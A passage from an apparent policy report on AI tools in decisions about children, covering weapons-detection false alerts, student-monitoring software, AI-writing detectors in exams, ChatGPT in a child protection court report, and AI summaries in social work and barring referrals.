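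The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train school executives and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations. It said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025 and reminded the police officers assigned to schools about after-hours procedures. Administrators who are worried about an alert must now contact one of two senior officials directly.

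The four students sued the school system, the police and Omnilert in November 2026, alleging negligence and false arrest, among other claims. Their complaint accuses school officials of having "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The district did have a protocol, so the stronger criticism is that nothing made anyone follow it. Omnilert apologised to the students but argued that the quick cancellation showed why human review matters.

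### Why a correct check did not protect them

The reviewers reached the right answer within two minutes, but the principal already had the alert and could call the police whatever they decided. A check protects people only if the harmful action cannot go ahead without it. A bank, for example, holds a payment that needs two signatures until the second person signs.

The warning also changed as people passed it on. It began as an automated request to check an object in a boy's hand, but by the time officers arrived it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which implied that somebody had seen a gun. A colleague in the officers' department had helped cancel the alert at 7:06. Omnilert says that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation, but according to the complaint, the officers who went to the school had not seen it.

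A stricter rule would let only named reviewers call the police in response to a computer alert. Someone who sees a gun, or hears about one from a pupil, should still call at once, because that is separate evidence. A principal who disagrees with the reviewers could also call, but should have to tell the police that trained staff had cancelled the alert.

The cancellation must also reach everyone who has the alert, including people still studying the picture. The system could stamp "cancelled" across the image on every phone. Anyone who passed on an alert would have to give its source and status. A message saying "computer alert, cancelled at 7:06" would probably not have brought eight officers with guns drawn. Reviewers would also need a direct line to the police dispatcher. The Inspector General warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved,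 according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

### Whether there is time to check

The rule should also bar armed officers from confronting a pupil because of an alert until someone has finished checking it. Two minutes is a long time if the gun is real, however. Let *p* be the chance that it is real, *L* the harm that police would prevent by not waiting if it is, and *H* the harm that an armed response does if it isn't. Acting before the check is worthwhile only if:

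*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

If an alert has a 1 per cent chance of being correct, sending police on the alert alone does more good than harm only if the harm prevented when the alert is correct is more than 99 times the harm done when it is false. That is possible, because responding to a real threat could save several lives, while responding to a false alert usually causes terror and humiliation. But a false alert also carries a small chance that an officer shoots a child, and responding to a correct one prevents less harm if the person carrying the gun has no immediate plan to fire it.

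Suppose reviewers wrongly cancel 5 per cent of alerts about real guns and rightly cancel 98 per cent of false alarms. After a cancellation, the odds that the gun is real would fall to about 1 in 1,940, and *L* would have to be roughly 1,940 times *H*. These error rates are invented, but even fairly careless reviewers would greatly reduce the odds.

Waiting would have done no harm at Kenwood, since the first officer arrived 19 minutes after the alert. In a faster-moving emergency, staff could use the two minutes to watch the live camera, lock an outside door or have an officer wait nearby. The rule would also need a time limit, because reviewers may not answer. If nobody replied within ninety seconds, for example, the principal could call the police and tell them the alert was unchecked.

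Fast alerts help only when the system detects the gun. Nashville's schools were also using Omnilert when a pupil shot and killed another in the Antioch High School cafeteria in January 2025. The district said the system did not detect the gun because of where the shooter was in relation to the cameras. False alerts have also continued. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists one in November 2025 at Parkville High, also in Baltimore County, after which staff moved pupils to another location.

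### Software that reads pupils' messages

In 2025, about 1,500 American school districts were using software from a company called Gaggle to scan the emails, documents and photographs in pupils' school accounts. Gaggle's reviewers check what the software flags and report serious concerns to the school.

The Associated Press obtained records of Gaggle's alerts from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, and published an analysis in August 2025. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 that were triggered by homework. A former pupil, Natasha Torkzaban, said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

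About one alert in three deserved attention, a much better rate than Omnilert's in Baltimore County and high enough to justify a quiet conversation. But no one can tell from the records how many pupils in danger the software missed.

The software could also remove the evidence needed to correct its mistakes. When it wrongly flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity, it deleted them from the pupils' accounts. Pupils could prove the mistake only because some had copies on their own devices. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

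The same report covers Polk County, Florida, whose schools have more than 100,000 pupils. Officers there said the school safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities hold people for a psychiatric examination if they may be a danger to themselves or others.

Roughly one alert in seven therefore ended with a child in hospital against his or her will. If most of these children were about to harm themselves, the software may have saved lives, but if few were, it put dozens of children through a frightening experience for nothing. The count alone doesn't show how many were, so someone would have to examine what doctors found in the 72 cases.

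### The arrest of a 13-year-old in Tennessee

In 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting online with classmates who had teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican, which she is not. When one asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother, Lesley Mathis, told the Associated Press that the girl was interrogated and strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at an alternative school.

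Unlike the camera system's alert at Kenwood, this one was accurate. The girl did write those words, and a reviewer who compared the alert with her message would have confirmed it. But the alert was misleading without the context of the earlier teasing, so checking its accuracy would not have prevented the arrest.

Tennessee requires people to report threats of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. The requirement makes sense where a principal might otherwise keep quiet about a real danger to protect the school's reputation. But monitoring software finds remarks that no adult would have overheard, and a principal who first spends an hour finding out what a student meant may break the law. In 2024 the state also made such a threat a felony, so a child whose remark is misread can now face a more serious charge.

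Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told the Associated Press that the school had not used the software as intended, and that the message should have been "a teachable moment". His criticism is fair, but Gaggle sells its software to schools that have a legal duty to report threats, and it can foresee what some of them will do with an alert. That duty does not oblige the police to arrest anyone, and they could have read the whole chat and spoken to the girl's parents first.

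### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former pupils, including Torkzaban, sued the Lawrence district in federal court on 1 August 2025. According to The Budget (2025), the student newspaper at Lawrence High School, they object to the removal of pupils' work and to round-the-clock scanning of every pupil's account without suspicion of anyone in particular. They argue that this violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press, and the Fourth, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The case therefore concerns whether a school may scan accounts at all, which must be settled before asking how much weight an alert deserves.

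The district's contract with Gaggle ended that summer. According to Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*, the district asked the court to dismiss the case partly because it had stopped using Gaggle, but did not disclose that it had moved to a similar product called ManagedMethods.

Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected that argument on 8 April 2026. She wrote that, apart from changing supplier, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior" (quoted in The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*). She allowed the constitutional claims against the district to continue, but removed the school board and two administrators as defendants. She also dismissed the graduates' requests for a declaration or an order to stop the monitoring, because it no longer affects them. She did not decide whether the monitoring is lawful.

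Vratil also found that the district had broken the state's open records law by failing to respond properly to pupils' requests for documents about the change of supplier. In September, Schneider (2026) reported in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that Vratil had since ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the pupils' legal fees. A jury trial is due in January 2027.

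The Lawrence school district argues that it needs monitoring software to comply with laws such as the Children's Internet Protection Act, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026). The act requires schools that receive certain federal subsidies to filter and monitor internet use, but it expressly does not require them to track what any identifiable pupil does online.

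The district may have a better argument in *Board of Education v. Earls* (2002), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let a school drug-test pupils in competitive after-school activities without suspecting any of them. But the Court stressed that the school did not give the results to the police or use them for discipline. Lawrence's monitoring also covers far more of a pupil's life than a drug test does.

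### The evidence for early contact

Schools and vendors argue that an early conversation can prevent a death. Lawrence officials told the Associated Press that the technology had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Baltimore County councilman Julian Jones said officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, though the district's update does not describe any.

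Such cases may well be real, but nobody knows what would have happened without the alert. Some of these pupils might have changed their minds, or a friend might have told a teacher. In 2023 the research organisation RAND reviewed software that monitors pupils for suicide risk and found little evidence of benefits or harms, and no study that had comprehensively examined the software's effect on youth suicide.

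There is better evidence that schools can respond early without punishing anyone. Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012) ran a randomised trial in 40 schools, where 201 pupils had made threats of violence. Some of the schools used a procedure in which a team finds out what the pupil meant and how serious the threat is. Pupils who made threats at these schools had about four times the odds of receiving counselling, and about a third of the odds of a long suspension, compared with those at the other schools. The trial measured how schools responded, so it cannot show whether the procedure prevented violence. It also was not limited to threats flagged by software.

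### The proof needed for each step

An alert can be enough to justify a conversation but not a search or an arrest. American law already sets different standards:

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A counsellor talks to the pupil | A reason for concern, without proof |
| School staff search the pupil's bag | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the search will find evidence of a crime or broken rule (*New Jersey v. T.L.O.*, 1985) |
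| Police briefly stop and pat down the pupil | Reasonable suspicion of a crime and that the pupil is armed and dangerous (*Terry v. Ohio*, 1968) |
| Police arrest the pupil | Probable cause to believe that the pupil committed a crime |
| The school suspends the pupil | Evidence of misconduct, and a chance for the pupil to reply |

A conversation with a student needs less proof than any other response to an alert, but that can change if police take part. If an officer joins and shuts the door, a 13-year-old may not feel free to leave, and the law may treat the child as being in custody.

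The closest precedent for a police search based on a gun alert is *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Officers searched a 15-year-old there and found one. The Supreme Court held the search unlawful because the officers had no reason to trust the caller, and it refused to lower the standard for reports about guns. It left open whether schools could search on weaker evidence. A camera alert that no one has checked resembles that call, except that a school district can calculate how often its alerts are right.

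The officers at Kenwood had a report from a principal, which police can normally trust more than an anonymous call. But in *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court held that when one police department makes a stop based on another's notice, the stop is lawful only if the department that issued the notice had reasonable suspicion. If a Maryland court reasons the same way, the outcome may depend on whether the cancelled alert still supported reasonable suspicion when the principal passed it on, regardless of how urgent it sounded to the officers who responded.

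Discipline is seldom as urgent as responding to a possible gun. A school can separate a pupil from others while it investigates, so it has little excuse for suspending anyone because of an alert alone. Washington's failed bill would have prohibited such suspensions.

In the Tennessee case, the message was reason enough for a counsellor to see the girl that morning. An arrest required probable cause to believe that she had made a criminal threat. The Supreme Court had held in *Counterman v. Colorado* in June 2023 that a conviction for a threat also requires proof that the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. The classmates who had been teasing her were the best witnesses to how they took the message, and they were at the same school.

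## AI-writing detectors and exam malpractice

Schools and exam boards also use software to check whether pupils wrote their own coursework. An *AI-writing detector* estimates whether an AI system produced a finished text. Pupils can lose a qualification if an exam board decides they cheated. According to Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026), malpractice penalties in 2025 included 1,125 cases in which a student lost a whole GCSE or A level and nearly 2,000 in which exam boards deducted marks. Ofqual does not say how many of these involved AI.

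### What the percentage measures

Some detectors use *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text's words are according to a language model. AI text tends to be predictable, so these detectors treat low perplexity as evidence that AI wrote the text. GPTZero works partly this way, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Another detector, Pangram, is a neural network trained to classify text without using perplexity.

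A detector may label an essay "98% AI-generated". Schnell explains in *Who Wrote This?* (2026) that this number could be the share of sentences that resemble AI writing, a ranking against other texts, or a raw score converted to a percentage. It is not necessarily the chance that AI wrote the essay, which also depends on how common AI essays are among those checked.

Schnell imagines a detector that flags 95 per cent of AI-written essays and 5 per cent of human ones. If AI wrote 1 per cent of all the essays, only 16 per cent of those flagged would be AI-written, but if it wrote half, 95 per cent would be. A teacher seldom knows which of these shares is closer to the real one.

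No software can avoid errors entirely if people and AI systems sometimes produce the same text. When human and AI essays are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

*E* = ½ × (1 − *D*)

Here *D* is the total variation distance between human and AI writing. It is 0 if both sources produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. If *D* were 0.9, even the best possible detector would misclassify about 5 per cent of essays. Nobody can calculate *D* for essays in general, because novelists, physicists and 15-year-olds write differently. Longer texts usually give a detector more evidence. Commercial detectors are less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

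Even a correct result from an AI-writing detector does not establish what the pupil did or whether the rules allowed it. The pupil may have asked a chatbot to tidy the grammar of her own essay, or she may have handed in a chatbot's essay unchanged.

### False positives on human writing

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag text that people wrote without help. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages that 99 published authors had written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19. The true false positive rate for Pangram and GPTZero could still be about 0.6 per cent, or 3 per cent if passages by the same author tend to get the same result. The passages were also by established writers, so the rates for pupils' work may differ.

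Other products do much worse. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of research by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78 per cent of human text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native English speakers before ChatGPT existed. False positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

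The risk of a false flag also depends on how a school uses a good detector. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) confirmed low false positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT, but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the count included less confident verdicts and "mixed" ones (part human, part AI). The risk to a pupil also grows with each essay submitted. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written essays, independently of one another, a pupil who writes five without AI has a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one false flag.

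Sometimes even researchers cannot tell whether a flag is false. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a detector classified 6.6 per cent of the text from the control group, which had not been given AI, as AI-generated. Some of those students may have used AI anyway, some may naturally write like a chatbot, and some of the flags may have been errors.

### Second languages and light editing

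In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by Chinese students for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of them, compared with 5.1 per cent of essays by American pupils aged about 13 or 14. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that Plagramme, a newer commercial detector, flagged 23.1 per cent of the same essays by Chinese students and none of those by American pupils. The paper also found no systematic bias against non-native speakers in Czech. Schnell also cites a study of essays for an American graduate admissions test, in which detectors built for that test did not disadvantage non-native writers.

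The bias therefore seems to have shrunk, and it varies by language and product. A school with many pupils still learning English would need results for pupils like its own, which a vendor's average would not provide.

Light AI editing is now a bigger problem than false positives on untouched human writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 642 abstracts of published articles, on the same abstracts after an AI model had improved the prose, and on new abstracts that the model wrote from the articles. The table shows the share that each detector flagged.

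| Text | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Original with its prose improved by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstract written by AI | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

The flags on recent originals may be correct, since some of those researchers probably used AI. The middle row matters most for pupils. The detectors often flagged text that AI had reworded, but a flag could not show whether the ideas were the author's own. The model's instructions allowed more than grammar correction, so these rates may be too high for a pupil who only used AI to fix spelling. Software designed to disguise AI text cut the detection rate to below 4 per cent. A pupil who openly uses a writing aid may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who sets out to cheat.

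Human editing can also change a detector's result. In Park and colleagues' study, professional editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent and lowered another's from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent. One of the three researchers works for the company that did the editing.

### What the exam boards and Ofqual require

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ) sets common rules for the main UK exam boards. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) lets teachers use detectors, but says the results should "form part of a holistic approach" and that teachers must consider all the available information. JCQ warns that a detector's accuracy can depend on a pupil's command of English, and suggests that a second detector may provide additional evidence. But this may add little. Karr and colleagues found that both Pangram and GPTZero tended to give higher scores to texts with more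 long words and academic vocabulary, so the two could make the same mistake.

JCQ recommends comparing suspect work with what the pupil has written in class or under supervision, including its spelling, vocabulary, tone and complexity. It asks schools only to consider whether a short discussion with the pupil would help, whereas Ofqual's briefing pack tells teachers who suspect AI use to ask the pupil to explain their thinking and describe how they worked.

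Teachers must also be confident that work is the pupil's own before they submit it to an exam board. Accepting suspect work without investigating is likely to count as malpractice by the teacher. If the pupil has not yet signed a declaration that the work is their own, the school resolves the matter itself. Once the pupil has signed, the school must report the case to the exam board.

This duty means the caution about detectors protects pupils less than it appears to. A score too weak to prove cheating may still make a teacher doubt the work, and a teacher who doubts it cannot sign. JCQ requires the work to be "demonstrably" the pupil's own, so in practice the pupil may have to remove the doubt.

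Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (April 2026) advises exam boards to treat detection tools "as sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants" and to consider the risk of false positives and false negatives. The advice note creates no new requirements and does not address schools directly.

JCQ explicitly bars an AI tool from being the only marker and requires a person to review all the work. Its wording on detectors is looser. The exam board Eduqas, in *Preventing AI Misuse in Assessments*, advises teachers not to rely "entirely" on them. Some schools set a stricter rule. One school's *Centre Malpractice Policy* states that detectors "do not constitute sole evidence" and requires decisions to rest on wider evidence, such as drafts, computer logs, interviews, known work and supervised rewriting. Pupils at other schools cannot rely on that wording. All of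 these texts allow a detector score to be the deciding basis for a penalty, provided that the file contains some other evidence.

### A case that the candidate denied

JCQ describes six real cases, and in four of them the candidates admitted using AI. A GCSE religious studies candidate denied it. An examiner for the exam board AQA had noticed that the candidate's typed exam script contained American spellings and language that seemed too sophisticated for GCSE. Detection software gave a high probability of AI use, and the candidate lost all the marks for that component.

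The school then reported that the candidate's results were out of line with earlier attainment. AQA ran the candidate's other work through the software, which flagged more components, and the candidate lost the marks for those as well. The candidate could have cheated, because nobody had disabled internet access on the computer. But JCQ mentions no interview and no search of the browsing history, which might have shown whether the candidate did. The detector seems to have determined which further components lost marks, although it was not the sole evidence.

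### One essay from suspicion to outcome

Suppose Amir, a 17-year-old who moved to England three years ago, hands in a 4,000-word history essay. His teacher runs it through a detector, which returns "87% AI". She rereads the essay and finds the writing smoother than in his class work.

The document's version history shows that Amir typed most of the essay over six weeks but pasted in 1,100 words late one evening. A colleague who has not seen the score interviews him. He explains his argument and sources well but cannot define two phrases in the pasted passage. He says he wrote the passage in Persian on his phone and had an AI tool translate it. He then spends an hour rewriting it under supervision and makes the same argument in plainer English.

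| Evidence | Independent of the detector? | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 87% | No, this is the detector's own output | A formal style, permitted help with grammar, or an error |
| Smoother style | No, the teacher had seen the score | Progress, or more time than he has in class |
| Pasted passage | Yes, the log existed before the check | He drafted it in another document |
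| Phrases he cannot define | Yes, if the interviewer chose the questions without knowing the score | Nerves, poor recall or limited spoken English |
| Plainer English under supervision | Yes, if someone who has not seen the score compares the texts | Time pressure, or no dictionary |

The evidence supports the narrow finding that the ideas are Amir's, but that a tool supplied the English wording of about a quarter of the essay and he did not acknowledge it. The Persian draft on his phone would help to confirm this. A teacher who took the score to mean that AI had written 87 per cent of the essay would have accused him of something much worse.

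In one of JCQ's cases, Amir has not signed the declaration, so the school can give him a warning and accept the supervised version. If he had signed, the school would have had to report him. In another case, an A-level art candidate lost every mark for the component after researching in their own language and using the translation tool DeepL without acknowledging it.

Version history can also help a school defend a penalty. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to order a high school to raise a pupil's grade and clear his record. A detector had flagged his history project, but the teacher had also found that he spent about 52 minutes in the document, compared with seven to nine hours for other pupils. A long typing record is weaker evidence of innocence, because a pupil can copy a chatbot's answer by hand from another screen.

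### How well teachers recognise AI text

The teacher's view of Amir's style would count as a second piece of evidence under most of these rules, even though she formed it after seeing the score. Even a view formed independently of the score may be worth little. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on how well people recognise AI content, includes an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke with 63 university lecturers. The lecturers correctly identified 57 per cent of AI texts and wrongly suspected 36 per cent of human ones.

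In Schnell's example with few AI essays, AI wrote 16 per cent of the flagged essays. If a lecturer as accurate as those in the experiment independently suspected a flagged essay, the chance that AI wrote it would rise only to about 23 per cent. If the lecturer suspected every flagged essay because of its score, the chance would stay at 16 per cent.

Even 23 per cent may be too high, because the formal vocabulary that raised the score may also make a reader suspicious, even one who has not seen the score. A pupil who has memorised impressive phrases could therefore receive a high score and arouse the reader's suspicion without having cheated. Recording a view of the style before running the detector prevents the score from influencing the reader, but the same vocabulary can still affect both.

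People can become much better at recognising AI-generated text. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes a study in which five people who often used AI for writing judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports that 254 Czech speakers improved when they were told immediately whether each answer was right. Many had started with mistaken ideas about what AI text looks like. Teachers seldom get such feedback, because a pupil who denies using AI may or may not be telling the truth.

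The people in these experiments were not judging the work of pupils they knew. JCQ considers teachers best placed to judge authorship because they know their pupils' usual work. This is plausible, but these experiments did not test it. Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, writes in *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026) that teachers now look for uncharacteristic style, unexpected quality and unusual length. Any of these is a good reason to talk to a pupil, but a motivated pupil's best essay could have all three.

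### Complaints about detector evidence

The clearest decisions on detector evidence concern university students. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, published several in July 2025. In one of its *AI and academic misconduct* cases, a student who had received a mark of zero pointed out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as genuine. The OIA upheld the complaint, even though it was satisfied that the panel had considered the later essay itself and had not relied only on the software.

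Interviews can go wrong too. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a student who was not a native English speaker and told a panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint and found that the university had never considered whether its detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. It also upheld a complaint from an international student who said the interview was too long after submission for them to remember the work well. But it rejected a complaint from a student who had not declared using AI for a dissertation but had told examiners about it.

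School pupils cannot complain to the OIA, and challenges to an exam board's penalty go first to the board itself. Ofqual now doubts that investigation can solve the problem for some coursework. In its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), dated 18 November, it told exam boards that it was increasingly difficult to establish who had written unsupervised work, especially extended writing. It will soon propose changes to coursework in A-level history and the three A-level English subjects. More supervised writing would give teachers direct evidence of authorship, but it could leave pupils less opportunity to research a question for weeks and redraft their answer, which coursework is partly meant to assess.

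## Machine-written text in child protection files

Social workers also use AI to write notes and reports, which can reach a judge. Unlike a risk score, which is obviously computer-generated, this text goes into a child's file under the social worker's name. A later reader may mistake it for the social worker's own observations and judgment, and so count it as the human evidence that a sole-basis rule requires.

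Even under a strict policy, AI-written text can influence decisions about children. Indiana allows its child services staff to summarise meeting notes with AI but forbids them to use it to support decisions about a child's safety. A colleague who makes such a decision a month later will still read the summary, perhaps without knowing that AI wrote it.

### The doll in the Victorian court report

In 2023 a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT when drafting a report on a young child for the Children's Court. The parents faced charges of sexual offences, though not against the child, and the court had already removed the child under interim orders. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator, reported the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

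The court report recorded that the father had used one of the child's dolls for sexual purposes. It later presented the same doll as a strength because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The department responsible for the child said such wording understated the risk.

Nobody has established how the mistake happened. These court reports include a section on family strengths, so the worker may have asked ChatGPT to write it, and the model may have used whatever in the notes seemed to fit.

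The worker's manager reviewed and approved the report. About a week after the department filed it, one of the department's lawyers read it on the day of another hearing, noticed the odd language and poor risk assessment, and suspected that the worker had used ChatGPT. The department withdrew the report and filed a new one. OVIC found that the error had not changed any decision about the child.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the writing look more professional, but denied entering personal information. The department could not check this, because its logs showed who had visited the website but not what they had typed. OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered names, partly because colleagues had watched the worker do so in demonstrations. The worker resigned, which limited the department's own enquiries.

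### A hundred more cases

The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year. It found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them, including American spelling, flattering descriptions of parents and sentences that made no sense. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from bad social work. The passage about the doll had the most potential to distort a risk assessment.

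One of the suspect passages described a home with "empty pizza boxes", a "musty odor" and mildew on the bathroom walls. This is good evidence about how the family lives if a worker saw it all, but the same text would be evidence only of an untidy house if the worker had typed "house very untidy" and ChatGPT had supplied the rest. Invented details like these would harm the parents, whereas the passage about the doll favoured them.

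OVIC found that the department had failed to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from disclosure, and that both breaches were serious. The department had general policies on technology and privacy but no rules on AI tools, and it did not train ordinary staff to use them. Nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. When the department asked them how they used it, ten replied. The department accepted that it had broken the privacy rules but called the court report an isolated incident.

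OVIC ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use such tools for their work. The department also had to block fifteen named products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly, watch for new ones, and stop staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. The duties to block and watch for tools ended on 5 November 2026, and OVIC does not appear to have extended them. The instruction to staff had no end date, and the department can keep the blocks in place.

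The order allowed that better tools or controls might justify a change. Current models are much less likely than the ChatGPT of 2023 to describe that doll as a strength. But the lawyer caught the error because the whole report read strangely, and would have had no reason to check a well-written report with one wrong fact.

### AI note-taking in British social work

Many British councils, by contrast, have given their social workers AI tools. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes how the tools record a meeting, transcribe it and summarise it into a standard template. The Christian charity CARE (2026) reports that research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, found 85 local authorities using them in social care.

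The institute's study, published in February 2026, is the main evidence on how these tools work in practice. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 English and Scottish authorities between spring and autumn 2025, according to the care advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). The study covered adults' and children's services. Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that almost all the social workers described real benefits. They spent less time on paperwork, and some said the tools improved their relationships with the people they worked with.

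The errors included bias and *hallucinations*, statements an AI system generates with no basis in its source. CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the social workers disagreed widely about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking them. Their employers still held them accountable for the text, often without giving them training or guidance, according to *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (Information for Practice, 2026).

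A set of 39 interviews can show what kinds of error occur, but not how common the errors are, how often workers check the text or how many hours they save. Councils' own evaluations have focused on efficiency rather than the effects on people receiving care.

A council that measures only the time a tool saves could reward social workers for approving notes unread. Suppose the tool saves 40 minutes of typing after a visit, and checking the note against the recording takes 25. A worker who checks the note saves only 15 minutes, so one who approves it unread would seem to be making better use of the tool.

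There is still a good case for these tools. A social worker who writes up a visit from memory that evening also forgets things and makes mistakes, and nobody can check the note against the conversation unless it was recorded. A worker who isn't typing can also watch the child. But the recording is what improves the evidence, so a council that deletes it as soon as the worker approves the note loses much of that benefit.

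A summary also involves choices that a transcript does not. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* quotes three scholars who compare an AI note-taker in healthcare to another clinician in the room, because it selects what to include and brings in assumptions. In child protection, a template with a box for "parental mental health" may lead a tool to put something in it.

### How one remark can become four documents

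Suppose a mother with a new baby tells a social worker, "I'm so tired I could die." The AI tool misreads the remark, and the worker approves its note without checking.

| Item in the file | Wording | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the visit | "I'm so tired I could die" | The mother |
| Generated note | Mother expressed suicidal thoughts | The recording, misread |
| AI summary of the case | History of suicidal ideation | The note |
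| Letter from a health visitor | Concerns about mother's mental health | The summary, which she read before writing |
| Court report | Several professionals have raised concerns | The note, the summary and the letter |

The last four items all rest on one remark that the tool misread. They add no more evidence than the letter in the earlier example that repeated a family's records, but the repetition is harder to spot because a social worker, a health visitor and the agency's records seem to agree. If the council has deleted the recording, the mother can only deny what the file appears to prove.

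The health visitor's letter would be independent evidence if she had herself seen the mother in distress and described it before reading the summary. Under a rule that only counts documents or professionals, the letter would count the same either way.

### Summaries of barring referrals

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of people legally barred from working with children or vulnerable adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Employers and others refer people to it. Almost 110,000 people are on the lists, and referrals rose by 9 per cent in the year to March 2026, according to the *Disclosure and Barring Service Annual Report and Accounts* (2026).

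In October 2026 the government published a transparency record for the DBS's new Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length. The tool reads the evidence sent with each online referral and produces a summary, with a citation for each point. The summary is attached to the case when a caseworker first opens it at triage, the stage where the caseworker decides what to do with the referral.

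About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 referrals a month, or three to four each per working day. That leaves about two hours for each referral if they do nothing else, which should often be enough to read the documents. The DBS requires caseworkers to read them and says they make every decision themselves. It names over-reliance on the summaries as a risk, and plans to manage it with training, guidance, management oversight and quality checks.

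The DBS tested the tool on made-up data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and finally on about 140 real cases. It has not published how accurate the summaries were. Even if the summaries of the 140 real cases had contained no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 2 per cent, or about 25 referrals a month.

Omissions may be the hardest errors to catch. The tool uses one model to search the documents for relevant passages, a second to describe images and a third to write the summary. Automated checks then compare the summary with the passages the search found. Illingworth points out that these checks cannot detect anything the search missed.

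Suppose a referral about a teaching assistant includes, on page 41, a note that he left his previous school after a similar complaint. If the search misses that page, every sentence of the summary may be true and correctly cited, but the allegation will look like the first against him. A caseworker who relied on the summary might close the case.

That error would be less likely to come to light than one against the teaching assistant. The DBS must tell anyone it proposes to bar what information it is relying on, and gives them eight weeks to respond. If it closes a case instead, nobody asks the children at his next school to comment.

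The only comparable figures come from another part of the British government. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 AI summaries the Home Office checked (22 per cent) failed. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so some of the failures may have been minor. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, adds that errors were more common than in the pilot, and that Home Office experts checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. The DBS uses different models on different documents, so its error rate could be much lower or higher, but the Home Office figures are a reason for the DBS to publish that rate.

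### What language models find in case notes

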